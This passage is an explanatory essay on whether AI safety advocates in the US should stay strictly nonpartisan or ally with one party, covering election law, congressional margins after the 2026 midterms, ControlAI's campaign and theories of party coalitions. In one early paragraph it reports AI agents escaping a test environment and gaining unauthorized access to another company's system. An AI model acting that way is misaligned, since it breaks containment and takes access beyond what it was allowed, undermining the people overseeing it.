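# Strict nonpartisanship or partisan alliance: how AI safety advocates should deal with political parties

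## The choice and the American rules that frame it

AI safety advocates are people and groups who push for public policy to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as humans losing control of AI systems or someone using them to cause mass casualties. In the United States, the Democrats and the Republicans compete for nearly every office with the power to act on those risks. Advocates must decide whether to stay out of that competition or ally with whichever party will listen. Campaigners on guns, abortion and nuclear weapons have faced the same decision.

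The choice between strict nonpartisanship and a partisan alliance grew more pressing in 2026. In July, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and gained unauthorized access to a system at Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident alarmed lawmakers, according to HeadTopics' *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. In November, Democrats won full control of Congress for the first time since 2023, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). But Donald Trump, a Republican who has resisted AI regulation, remains president until January 2029.

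Much of the disagreement among advocates is about two claims. The first concerns issue ownership, the public's habit of linking an issue with one party and trusting that party more to handle it. According to this claim, one party's ownership of an issue leads to reactive opposition, in which the other party fights a policy because its rival has adopted it, not because of what the policy does. The second claim is that gains won with one party disappear after government turnover, when an election changes which party holds the presidency or a chamber of Congress. People who believe both claims tend to favor staying out of party politics, while people who doubt them see less to lose in taking a side.

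### Three strategies

Strict nonpartisanship means arguing for policies to everyone without endorsing, funding or joining any party or candidate. A group that follows it can brief senators of both parties, draft bills and even buy advertisements about them, but it does not say who should win elections.

A partisan alliance is a lasting exchange in which a movement gives one party money, votes or workers and the party takes up the movement's cause. Both sides have to expect the exchange to continue, so a single donation to a single Democrat does not create an alliance.

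Two-party support lies between strict nonpartisanship and partisan alliance. A group with this strategy backs candidates in both parties who are sympathetic on one issue, whatever their other views. It would fund a Republican who wants to outlaw abortion and a Democrat who wants to protect it, as long as both would vote for safety tests on AI models.

In practice, two-party support can be hard to distinguish from alliance. If nearly all the sympathetic candidates in some year are Democrats, a group that funds sympathetic candidates of either party will spend nearly all its money on Democrats, and its accounts will look like those of a party ally. Unlike an ally, the group would back a sympathetic Republican against a lukewarm Democrat, but outsiders may have to wait for such a race to find out.

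### Nonpartisan, bipartisan and moderate

A group is nonpartisan if it backs no party. A coalition or bill is bipartisan if it has backers in both major parties, and a demand is moderate if meeting it would require little. These are different things in AI policy, though people often use the words interchangeably.

ControlAI, an advocacy group, wants the law to prohibit the development of superintelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. This is among the most far-reaching demands in the field, yet the group calls itself "strictly non-partisan", aims to inform lawmakers across the political spectrum, and says it has helped citizens send their elected officials more than 195,000 messages in support of a ban. It can seek a ban without endorsing any candidate. A group with a modest demand, such as requiring AI companies to report serious accidents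 to a federal office, could still be entirely partisan if it gave every dollar it raised to Democratic candidates.

Sweeping demands can also win bipartisan backing. Conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice all signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The signatories wanted the ban to stand until scientists broadly agreed that developing superintelligence would be safe and the public strongly supported doing so, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

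The confusion causes practical problems. An adviser who tells a group to "stay bipartisan" might mean that it should endorse no one, find a Republican co-sponsor, or ask for less. A group could easily give up half its program to win over Republicans whose real objection was to its donors.

### Who may do what in elections

"Nonpartisan" has another meaning in American law, based on tax status. Charities under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code, the usual form for research institutes and think tanks, may not support or oppose any candidate for public office. They can publish research on AI risk, brief officials, host debates open to all the candidates and do limited lobbying. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income. A charity that endorses a candidate risks losing its tax exemption. When a charity calls itself nonpartisan, then, it is describing a legal duty, and its staff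 may well think the wider movement should ally with a party.

Social welfare organizations, which fall under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, have more political freedom than charities. They may lobby without limit for their cause, and they may campaign for or against candidates as long as campaigning is not their main activity. Their donors get no tax deduction, but the groups need not disclose who those donors are, hence the term "dark money". The CAIS Action Fund, sister organization of the research charity Center for AI Safety, is a 501(c)(4) that describes itself as nonpartisan. Tax law bars charities from campaigning for candidates but would allow the fund to do some, so the fund's nonpartisanship is a strategic choice.

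A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections. It must disclose its donors, and it may not give money to candidates or parties or coordinate its advertising with them. It can therefore help an allied party only through independent spending, mostly on advertisements for the party's candidates or against their opponents. Super PACs date from 2010, the year the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United v. FEC*. Since then, corporations and very wealthy individuals have become a major and growing source of election money, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

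Advocates combine these forms, so their strategy is hard to infer from any single committee. Pigman (2026), in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, called Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards, a super PAC and reported that it planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* describes it more precisely as a 501(c)(4) that passes money to three super PACs: the nonpartisan Public First, the Democratic Jobs and Democracy, and the Republican Defending Our Values. The AI company Anthropic gave the parent group $20 million on the condition that it not be used to influence federal elections. Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million from other donors, whom the group has not named, had still reached the super PACs.

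The network as a whole supports both parties, although Jobs and Democracy on its own would look like one half of a partisan alliance. The network's main opponent, the industry-funded Leading the Future, has the same structure, with one vehicle for Democrats and another for Republicans (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*).

### Votes, vetoes and orders

The rules for making law determine what an alliance could deliver. An ordinary bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives, a majority in the Senate and the president's signature. Senators can block most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster, and it takes 60 of the 100 senators to stop them. Overriding a president's veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

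In the Congress that convenes in January 2027, Democrats will not have enough seats to pass a federal AI statute without Republican votes. They will hold the Senate by 56 to 44, their largest margin in 16 years, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*. In the House they have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every member voted and every Democrat supported an AI safety bill, it would still need four Republican senators to end debate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

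| Period | President | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to January 2023 | Biden (Democrat) | Democratic | Democratic (50–50, with the vice president breaking ties) |
| January 2023 to January 2025 | Biden (Democrat) | Republican | Democratic (51–49) |
| January 2025 to January 2027 | Trump (Republican) | Republican | Republican (53–47) |
| From January 2027 | Trump (Republican) | Democratic | Democratic (56–44) |

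Since 2021, each party has held the presidency and both chambers of Congress together once, for about two years, and neither had close to 60 senators during that time. New Congresses begin on January 3 and new presidents take office on January 20, so a new Congress overlaps with an outgoing president for 17 days.

Blocking a bill is far easier than passing one. *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Walker, says the new Congress "can investigate, fund, delay, and decline". Committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without any Republican votes. A Senate majority can refuse to confirm the president's nominees to agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. A Democratic Congress also makes broad preemption, in which federal law overrides state AI laws, considerably less likely. An allied party that controls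 even one chamber can therefore help a movement defend an existing law.

Lawmakers have ways around the thresholds. Budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending measures, lets the Senate act by simple majority. Republicans tried to use it in 2025 to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Lawmakers can also attach a measure to a bill that the president needs too much to veto. In December 2026, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported on plans to do this with limits on AI chip exports. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggested using the annual defense bill, since Trump wants more military spending and money for the war with Iran. Brendan Steinhauser, who has an interest in the outcome as head of the advocacy group The Alliance for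 Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass as high as 65%. Opponents of regulation can use the same route, and some tried to add preemption to the previous year's defense bill but failed after substantial resistance from both parties.

A president can also act without Congress by issuing an executive order, but a successor can revoke it just as easily. McQue (2026) noted in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* that Trump rolled back AI policies from the Biden years. Common Dreams' *'What Oligarchy Looks Like'* pointed out that any future president can likewise overturn Trump's order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. Trump's orders remained in force after the midterms. Advocates can therefore win policies fastest through the White House, but that is also where a change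 of party does the most damage.

A single party can pass laws more easily in many states than in Congress. When it holds the governorship and both legislative chambers, known as a trifecta, it can usually pass a law without the other party's help. NPR's *Midterm voters ended the long-running GOP dominance in state legislatures* (2026) projected 22 Democratic trifectas, 17 Republican trifectas and 10 divided states after the election. This count excludes Nebraska, where Republicans control the governorship and the legislature's only chamber. *Forget DC. Democrats will dominate state capitals in 2027* (Mathis, 2026) confirmed the Democratic figure in December. An alliance with the governing party could therefore be enough to pass an AI law in about 40 states, although Congress could still preempt it.

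### Where the parties stand in late 2026

In 2024, AI did not divide Washington by party. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) described the main split as between people who trusted government to write good rules for AI and people who feared that such rules would protect big companies from competition. Both groups included Democrats and Republicans. By September 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) was describing a divide so wide that agreement on federal regulation looked almost unimaginable, probably until early 2029.

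Trump accounts for much of that change. He wants companies to build faster and beat China, and in September he dismissed new safety warnings, saying "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen. Before the midterms he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority, according to HeadTopics. But in September he also signed an accord with the heads of leading AI companies that provides for internal and external auditors, but it is voluntary, and he speaks of "self-policing", according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. The White House has also asked Congress for a national AI framework that would protect children, hold down electricity costs and displace much of what the states have done.

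Some Republicans have broken with him, by very different amounts:

- Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is investigating AI's "existential risk", and Senator John Thune of South Dakota has worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them.
- Representative Jay Obernolte of California introduced a bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend work on an AI model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes.
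- Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, said in September that "we must slow down development". He lost in November to Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who wants to ban superintelligence.
- Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas is co-chair, with two Democrats, of a new House caucus on AI safety that has more than two dozen members.

These are individuals, and most of them ask for testing and reporting. There is no sign of eleven Republican senators who would vote to override a veto. It is easier to imagine four who would help end debate on a narrow bill, though Trump could still veto it.

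Democrats largely agree that the matter is urgent, but Basu reported that they had "no comparable doctrine" on what to do about it. Among the more cautious, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wants a bipartisan committee with subpoena power, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland has pressed OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews. Others want companies to keep a working way to shut their systems down. Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, goes furthest. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. His bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models, according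 to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

They also differ on how much they need the other party. Representative Yvette Clarke of New York told McQue she hoped enough Republicans would join to make the Democrats' efforts bipartisan, and Sanders thought Trump might still be persuadable because he "changes his mind every day". Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has been rewriting Obernolte's bill to preempt only state laws weaker than the federal standard. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

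## The case for staying out of party politics

Advocates of strict nonpartisanship argue that lasting law needs votes from both parties and that a cause linked to one party repels the other. They add that the parties alternate in power, and that experts keep their authority only while they seem to have no other agenda. They disagree about how much public attention to seek. Some would keep AI out of the headlines so that Congress can act unnoticed, while others want a public coalition so broad that nobody can call it Democratic or Republican.

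### A sponsor from each party

Any AI safety bill in the next Congress will need at least four Republican senators to end debate. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group with its own model AI safety bill. To win Republican votes, he told advocates in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025) to insist that every bill they endorse have co-sponsors from both parties. He also advised them to check open letters for insults to either party and to hire Republicans if they had too few, so that someone in the office could say whether a draft sounded neutral. He thought most people could unlearn their partisan habits at work, such as comparing AI to global warming or COVID, with about four hours of training.

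Green-Lowe's main example of breaking the rule is President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to report the results of red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. He called it careless to push for an order that only one party supported. He thought it would reduce catastrophic risk only slightly, since a company could report that its model seemed risky and then release it anyway. He argued that real safety would take further laws, and that going around legislators made those harder to pass. A reader replied that companies forced to report bad results have a strong incentive to improve them. The reader has a point if Congress was never going to act, because waiting for Republican sponsors would have produced no policy.

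An advocate who follows Green-Lowe's rule still has to judge what a bill would do, because having sponsors from both parties doesn't make a bill good. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft bill in June 2026 that would have stopped states from requiring tests of AI models before release, but would still have let them regulate how people use AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation attacked the draft in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* and ran advertisements against freezing state AI laws in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state.

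### How a cause comes to belong to one party

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay written before the 2026 midterms, uses climate change as a warning. Climate campaigners appealed to everyone with a message about saving the planet for the next generation, but the issue still split the parties. Carbon taxes and drilling limits threatened certain industries, which spent decades and billions of dollars making climate look like a left-wing cause. The proposed solutions also resembled things the left already wanted, such as regulation and international coordination. Then activists took up one unrelated cause after another, and skeptical Republicans concluded that climate policy was part of a package they disliked.

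AI safety has similar weaknesses, because regulating technology companies sounds left-wing and beating China sounds right-wing. The essay calls bipartisanship "an unstable equilibrium that hostile actors will actively try to push you out of".

If hostile actors can make an issue partisan, advocates do not control whether theirs becomes partisan, and their restraint may achieve little. The essay argues that they can at least avoid making their opponents' attacks easier, and can recruit champions in both parties who have their own reasons to care. This is sensible, but the climate example cannot show how much it would help, because the fossil fuel industry might have succeeded even against a movement that talked only about carbon.

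The Biden order is a harder case for the essay. A reader of Green-Lowe's post argued that advocates had only offered technical proposals to the people in power, and that the administration created lasting Republican opposition just by adopting some of them. Green-Lowe doubted that Republicans were deeply opposed. The Republican staffers he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks. They disliked regulation in general, wanted to reject everything Biden had done, and were waiting to hear Trump's position. But Trump then resisted regulation, and most of his party followed. A president can make an issue partisan whatever advocates do, so by staying neutral they avoid only the polarization they would have caused themselves.

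How much harm that polarization would do depends on how much legislation is needed. Even a party that opposed AI regulation would probably accept a few measures, such as penalties for using AI to build biological weapons. People who think a few such measures would be enough can therefore tolerate a partisan fight more easily than those who want binding limits on the most powerful systems.

### Power changes hands

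The essay also pointed out that Republicans would hold the presidency until at least 2028 and that Democrats might not win it then. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years cannot wait for a friendlier government. The argument still holds now that the midterms have changed control of Congress. A group that had allied with Republicans in 2025 would now face a Democratic Congress, and one that had allied with Democrats would still face a Republican president.

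A group organized within one party can shrink quickly when that party loses an election. Britain's Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 Conservative members of Parliament (MPs) at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election, according to lgonza. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* attributes the drop to the fragility of organizing within a single party. The network kept its appeal among Conservatives, with about 37% of the party's MPs at its peak and about 40% after the election, but the party had lost power and had only 121 MPs left in the House of Commons.

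Critics object that neutrality between a receptive party and a hostile one rewards the hostile one. A reader of the essay argued from the left that progressives already wanted to restrain AI, and that advocates had missed one of their biggest chances by courting a right that was "all 'go industry, go war'". The author replied that much of the left thought AI was a scam and so rejected the premise that it would transform the world, while Republicans such as Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis had expressed serious concern.

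The author's view of the left looks dated by late 2026, since Democrats in Congress largely treat AI as urgent and Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. A better reply is that a group can stay neutral about candidates while publicly criticizing every senator who votes against safety tests and praising every senator who votes for them. But senators can easily ignore criticism from a group that will never help to defeat them. Green-Lowe's rule adds to the problem because it lets the less willing party decide which bills the group may endorse.

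### The authority of experts

The essay opens with an imaginary astronomer who has found an asteroid with an even chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She gives television interviews, briefs Congress and sets up an institute to deflect the asteroid, but she also tweets constantly about zoning reform. Even if she is right about zoning, people will wonder how real the asteroid can be if she has time for other causes, and will start to see her as one more political activist.

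The author thinks AI safety advocates behave like this astronomer, and distinguishes the politics they cannot avoid, such as licensing and treaties, from "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration or the Middle East. Every such opinion makes the advocate, and the whole movement, less credible to people who disagree. The author therefore recommends that safety organizations take positions only on AI, that people in public safety roles keep their other causes to themselves, and that the movement cultivate champions on both the left and the right. Some advocates would also avoid associating with AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as biased models, because many people associate it with the left. They would avoid attacking it too, since a public quarrel could also make AI safety look partisan.

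One reader tested the argument on Richard Stallman, the free software campaigner, who posts about dozens of subjects, and still had no doubt that Stallman considered climate change an existential threat. The author answered that every unrelated opinion pushes some people away and does nothing for the main cause. That may well be right, but the essay gives no estimate of how many people leave or how much their support mattered.

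The single-cause argument is also not an argument for strict nonpartisanship. The author calls the idea of staying out of politics stupid, and the proposed ban on endorsements might exempt those related to AI safety. An astronomer who endorses a candidate because he will pay for the deflection mission is still talking about the asteroid, and she could endorse candidates of either party on that basis. A lasting alliance would be riskier, because the party would want her to help with the rest of its program, or at least stay silent about it.

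### Keeping quiet

In 2021, Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon supplied the theory behind the quiet version in Slow Boring's *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress*. They noticed that a supposedly gridlocked Congress kept passing major laws with votes from both parties. These included a rewrite of federal school policy, a $305 billion infrastructure law, tougher rules on money laundering and $35 billion for clean energy research. Yglesias and Bazelon argue that most of these laws passed because they got little attention.

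Yglesias and Bazelon's explanation is that voters now judge members of Congress largely by what they think of the president, so a popular, well-known law that passes with votes from both parties helps the president's party and hurts the other one. Members of the other party therefore have a reason to vote against a famous bill even if they like its contents, and their own primary voters may punish them for supporting it. These members can safely vote for an obscure bill because it gives the president no visible victory. Yglesias and Bazelon cite the political scientist Frances Lee, who found that presidential leadership on an issue tends to increase partisan disagreement about it in Congress.

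They advise advocates to brief staffers, do research and drafting for interested members, and accept some odd changes to the final bill. They also recommend avoiding partisan labels. The clean energy money was not presented as climate legislation, and a science funding bill won 68 votes in the Senate after some anti-China language was added. An AI safety group that took this advice might try to get funding for government testing of models, or protection for whistleblowers, into a larger bill that few people would read.

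Yglesias and Bazelon say that loud partisan advocacy can help to pass bills only if it leads to a landslide. The landslide would have to be very large, since even the Democrats' victory in November 2026 did not give them the votes to end debate or override a veto.

The thesis has two weaknesses as a guide for AI safety advocates. First, its examples are mostly obscure bills that passed, but a great many obscure bills die without anyone noticing. Second, obscurity probably helps most when no powerful interest objects, and AI companies employ lobbyists to follow the kind of provision that voters miss.

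Some famous bills have also passed with votes from both parties. On the last day of the 2021–22 Congress, Daniel Stid credited the "secret" Congress with the infrastructure law, the CHIPS and Science Act and the Respect for Marriage Act. These laws were not secret, and Yglesias and Bazelon themselves had remarked on the heavy coverage of Biden's infrastructure plan. Perhaps only the negotiations need to be quiet, in which case bills on a well-known issue like AI could still win votes from both parties.

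Silence also has drawbacks. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warned that premature campaigns can harden opposition. When even California could not enact SB 1047, a fairly modest AI safety bill, he feared that policymakers elsewhere would think the case for safety was weak. Green-Lowe replied that years of silence would have looked worse, because people would have asked why experts who expected a catastrophe had never tried to pass a law to prevent it.

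### A coalition too broad to label

ControlAI is the clearest example of public nonpartisan advocacy. In December 2024, it began approaching British parliamentarians. It had no contacts among them and about three full-time staff for the work. The staff explained the risk of human extinction from AI and asked each politician to sign a public statement. The statement says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and calls on the United Kingdom to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

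By May 5, 2026, 125 politicians had signed, 93 at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and nearly half of the politicians it met who did not already support the cause signed afterwards. The supporters named in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include Viscount Camrose, a former Conservative minister for AI, Anneliese Dodds of Labour and Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party.

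Some of them have gone beyond signing. In March 2026, 11 MPs from those three parties, ranging from John McDonnell on Labour's left to the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, proposed an amendment that would let the government order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Later in the year, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's own bill, which would make developing superintelligence a crime punishable by prison. He introduced it as an individual member, without the government's backing, and such bills very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who is leading the campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that the new prime minister's appointment of an AI minister who attends cabinet was significant. There is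 no evidence that ControlAI caused the appointment.

The numbers come largely from ControlAI, and lgonza belongs to a group that works with it and declares a potential conflict of interest. But the signatories' names are public, and they show that politicians from rival parties will sign an alarming claim about AI. It is less clear that the method would produce law in Washington. A British government with a majority can pass a bill without the opposition, or ignore a cross-party petition. The statement also asked the government to keep an existing promise, whereas Trump has promised vetoes.

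ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but these produced only an estimated 5 to 10 of the signatures. Nearly all the rest came from private conversations much like those Yglesias and Bazelon recommend, except that ControlAI asked for a public commitment at the end. It has started the same work in the United States and had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026).

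Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after a violent attack by someone who feared AI, argues that the movement should reach well beyond politicians. It suggests that the movement warned people about AI before building a broad coalition that could turn their anger into political action. On this view, frightened people will act with or without the movement, so advocates should give them something useful to do.

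### Rising salience in 2026

At the start of 2026, many members of Congress had not yet taken a clear position on AI. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), which used the AI model Claude to analyze their statements, found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 of them. Among the rest, awareness of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work) did not follow party lines. Views on existential risk divided by party only at the extremes.

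Then AI became a much more prominent political issue. In March 2026, Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* predicted that AI would become a key issue for voters. ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* later described escaped models, protests against data centers and a level of public attention that felt "really different than it did even six months ago".

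This leaves less room for quiet advocacy. Trump has made AI one of his own issues, and Lee's research suggests that voting becomes more partisan when a president does that. Members of both parties will also see a high-profile AI law as a victory for somebody. Advocates can still work quietly on technical provisions in larger bills, but they can't make other groups do the same. Every message that ControlAI's supporters send to officials makes it a little harder for another group to get a bill through unnoticed.

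As AI gets more public attention, loud campaigns reach more people, but advocates have less control over the message. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht predicts that popular arguments against AI will become tied to the biggest political disputes of the moment. Democrats who dislike Trump can attack his closeness to the technology industry, which will win over other Democrats and repel Republicans. Other themes, such as child safety and distrust of large technology companies, appeal to people in both parties.

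Schneier on Security argues that the main divide is between populists and defenders of institutions, and that Trump's order on AI favored economic elites over the consumer protections that populists want. If that is right, a coalition against the AI companies could include populists from both parties. But many would join out of concern for jobs or their children, and laws on those subjects might satisfy them without reducing the risk that humans lose control of AI.

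### Leaving elections to the industry

The industry-funded network Leading the Future spends money on elections, while strictly nonpartisan groups do not. ControlAI can brief a senator who supports safety tests, but it can't help her when the industry pays for advertisements against her. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argues that a president sincerely concerned about AI could easily slow its development and force companies to take safety measures. If so, a group that sits out the primaries may be giving up its best chance to influence policy.

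ControlAI's record is partial evidence that a credible group can win support without much money. lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between industry representatives and British ministers from late 2024 through 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Even so, 125 politicians signed. But the companies were meeting the ministers who make policy, while ControlAI was mostly meeting ordinary members of Parliament. Those members also run under strict spending limits and don't have to fear an American super PAC.

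Nonpartisans can also answer that the movement should divide the work. Charities must stay neutral by law, and other groups can support sympathetic candidates in both parties. This is hard to reconcile with the single-cause argument, which holds that all advocates share the same credibility. If one researcher's tweets about housing can damage the whole movement, another group's campaign advertisements can too, and the neutral groups will lose some credibility over elections they stayed out of.

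## The case for allying with the receptive party

More than a hundred British politicians have signed ControlAI's statement, but the group's bill against superintelligence will probably never pass without the government's backing. Supporters of a partisan alliance think this usually happens to causes that aren't allied with a party. In the US House of Representatives, the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills get a vote, and its committee chairs decide which get a hearing. Democrats will hold those positions from January 2027. A movement in their coalition can ask for a vote as a partner, rather than relying on briefings to persuade them as outsiders must.

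### Parties as coalitions of groups

*A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) describes parties as coalitions of narrow interests, each of which wants particular policies. In a review of this school of thought, McCarty and Schickler (2018) explain that older theories put officeholders first, while the group theory treats a successful politician mainly as a reliable agent of the groups that make up the party. If parties are instead teams of politicians who adopt whatever policies will win votes, as is commonly thought, a movement should persuade the public and wait for the politicians to follow.

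Bawn and colleagues argue that groups have the most influence when a party nominates its candidates. A group that helps choose a nominee can get a legislator who already agrees with it, which is easier than converting one who owes it nothing. They also argue that parties try to please voters only when they must to win, and that this is often a weak constraint because voters know little about politics. A group can therefore get a policy that few voters asked for, provided the party doesn't lose an election over it.

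This is encouraging for AI safety advocates, because few voters share their main worry. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A party that answers to its groups could still adopt safety tests for advanced models if one well-organized group insisted on them, whereas a party that followed voters would deal with jobs and chatbots first and might never get to the risk of losing control of AI.

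But AI companies can use the same method, and they have more money than the advocates. The theory doesn't rule out their joining either party's coalition. It explains how organized groups prevail over inattentive voters, but AI policy has organized groups on both sides, and voters are paying more attention than they used to.

### What labor and the Christian right gave and got

The political scientist Daniel Schlozman, in *When Movements Anchor Parties*, compared five American movements that tried to gain a place in a party. Organized labor joined the Democrats in the 1930s and the Christian right joined the Republicans from the late 1970s, and both alliances lasted. The abolitionists gained a place in the Republican Party but lost it as Reconstruction, the remaking of the South after the Civil War, collapsed. The Populists of the 1890s and the anti-Vietnam War movement never gained one.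 Schlozman calls the successful movements "anchoring groups", which give up acting independently to ally with a party and then influence its program for decades.

In such an alliance, the movement provides votes, or the money, time and personal networks that bring in votes, and the party provides policy in return. In 1936, union leaders spent millions of dollars to reelect Franklin Roosevelt through an organization called Labor's Non-Partisan League. By 1944, the union president Sidney Hillman was influential enough that he probably blocked a conservative southerner from becoming Roosevelt's running mate.

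The Christian right's alliance with the Republican Party took shape at events like a gathering of 15,000 conservative evangelicals in Dallas in August 1980. Ronald Reagan told them he knew they could not endorse him, but that he endorsed them. As charities, churches had the same legal duty of neutrality that AI research institutes have today, but the alliance formed through separate groups such as the Moral Majority.

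Parties refuse most movements. In an interview excerpted in *Daniel Schlozman* (Zeringue, 2015), Schlozman said that a party accepts a movement only if it prefers that movement to other paths to a majority. The party's idealists may be enthusiastic, but its pragmatists also have to believe that the movement will help win elections without upsetting the rest of the coalition. Groups already in the coalition also have a say. Brokers, people with deep ties to both sides, do much of the persuading. They explain to the party what it would gain and find candidates whom both sides can support.

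AI safety advocates can offer money and expertise but not many votes. A March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office against the AI race drew a couple of hundred people at most, according to Transformer. Labor unions, which already belong to the Democratic coalition, might welcome a partner that also wants to restrain AI companies, but they would expect it to care about jobs.

The antiwar movement is a warning for advocates who hope to gain influence by taking government posts. Many of its members rose to the top of the Democratic Party. But Schlozman told Engler and Engler, in *How to Take Over a Political Party*, that they brought no organized movement with them and that some became hawks. AI safety experts who joined a Democratic administration one by one could have the same problem, since nobody outside the administration would be able to reward them for keeping to their positions.

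Movements also have to make concessions to be accepted by a party. In the late 1940s, labor expelled its Communist-led unions, which contained its most dedicated organizers. The Christian right had to accept coming second to economic conservatives in Reagan's party for a long time. An ally also loses some freedom to criticize, because it has to protect its friends in office. AI safety groups that want testing might have to disown those that want a ban on superintelligence, if Democratic pragmatists decided that the ban was losing them votes. This isn't certain to happen, since Abdul El-Sayed supported such a ban and still won a Senate seat in Michigan.

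Schlozman thinks an alliance is worth what a movement gives up for it, because a party can drop an outside movement as soon as the public loses interest. The Christian right kept its influence after its share of the population had stopped growing. But his interviewers pointed out that labor, despite its alliance, had never won serious reform of labor law, and had perhaps gained less than the campaign for same-sex marriage, which never anchored a party. Schlozman conceded that the marriage campaign had succeeded by changing the culture, and that he might have given it the wrong advice.

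Whether AI safety advocates need an alliance therefore depends on what they want. Schlozman says a group seeking "some sliver of policy" should work with both parties, as drug companies do, and recommends alliance to movements that want to change who holds power. A rule requiring companies to report accidents is a sliver of policy, but forcing some of the world's richest companies to stop building what they consider their most valuable product is much closer to changing who holds power.

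The sociologist Frances Fox Piven rejects both courses. Commons Library's *Should we disrupt the Democratic Party or try to take it over?* sets out her view that poor people's movements win from outside, by causing crises that politicians must resolve. Schlozman replies that no American movement has kept up that kind of militancy across society for decades. Advocates who can bring only a few hundred people onto the streets can't realistically try this strategy, although local opponents of data centers may be able to.

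### One friendly term

Some advocates think building consensus would take too long. If the most dangerous AI systems arrive within a few years, safety depends on whether the government in power at the time is willing to control them. One term of a friendly government might then be worth more than a broad agreement that took a decade to build, even if the next government reversed all its policies.

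*The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* applies this argument to a particular election. Seth Herd cites forecasts that put much of the probability in the 2029 to 2033 presidential term. He believes a president has many ways to restrain AI companies without new laws from Congress. As evidence that a government would use them, he cites officials' quick, if erratic, response when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared dangerously good at hacking. Herd expects candidates of both parties to promise caution about AI in the general election, so voters will have to identify the sincere ones in the primaries. Advocates have until about the end of 2027 to find sincere candidates or persuade others.

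Herd would accept a concerned president from either party, so his argument supports an alliance only if one party has much better candidates. A commenter who went through the field found no obvious choice:

- Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, a Democrat, wants a moratorium on new data centers, but she has called AI a bubble.
- Vice President JD Vance, a Republican, has read *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and takes the technology seriously, but he wants to speed it up.
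- Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a Democrat, has pressed for screening of synthetic DNA to prevent AI-assisted bioweapons, but his wider plans are unclear.
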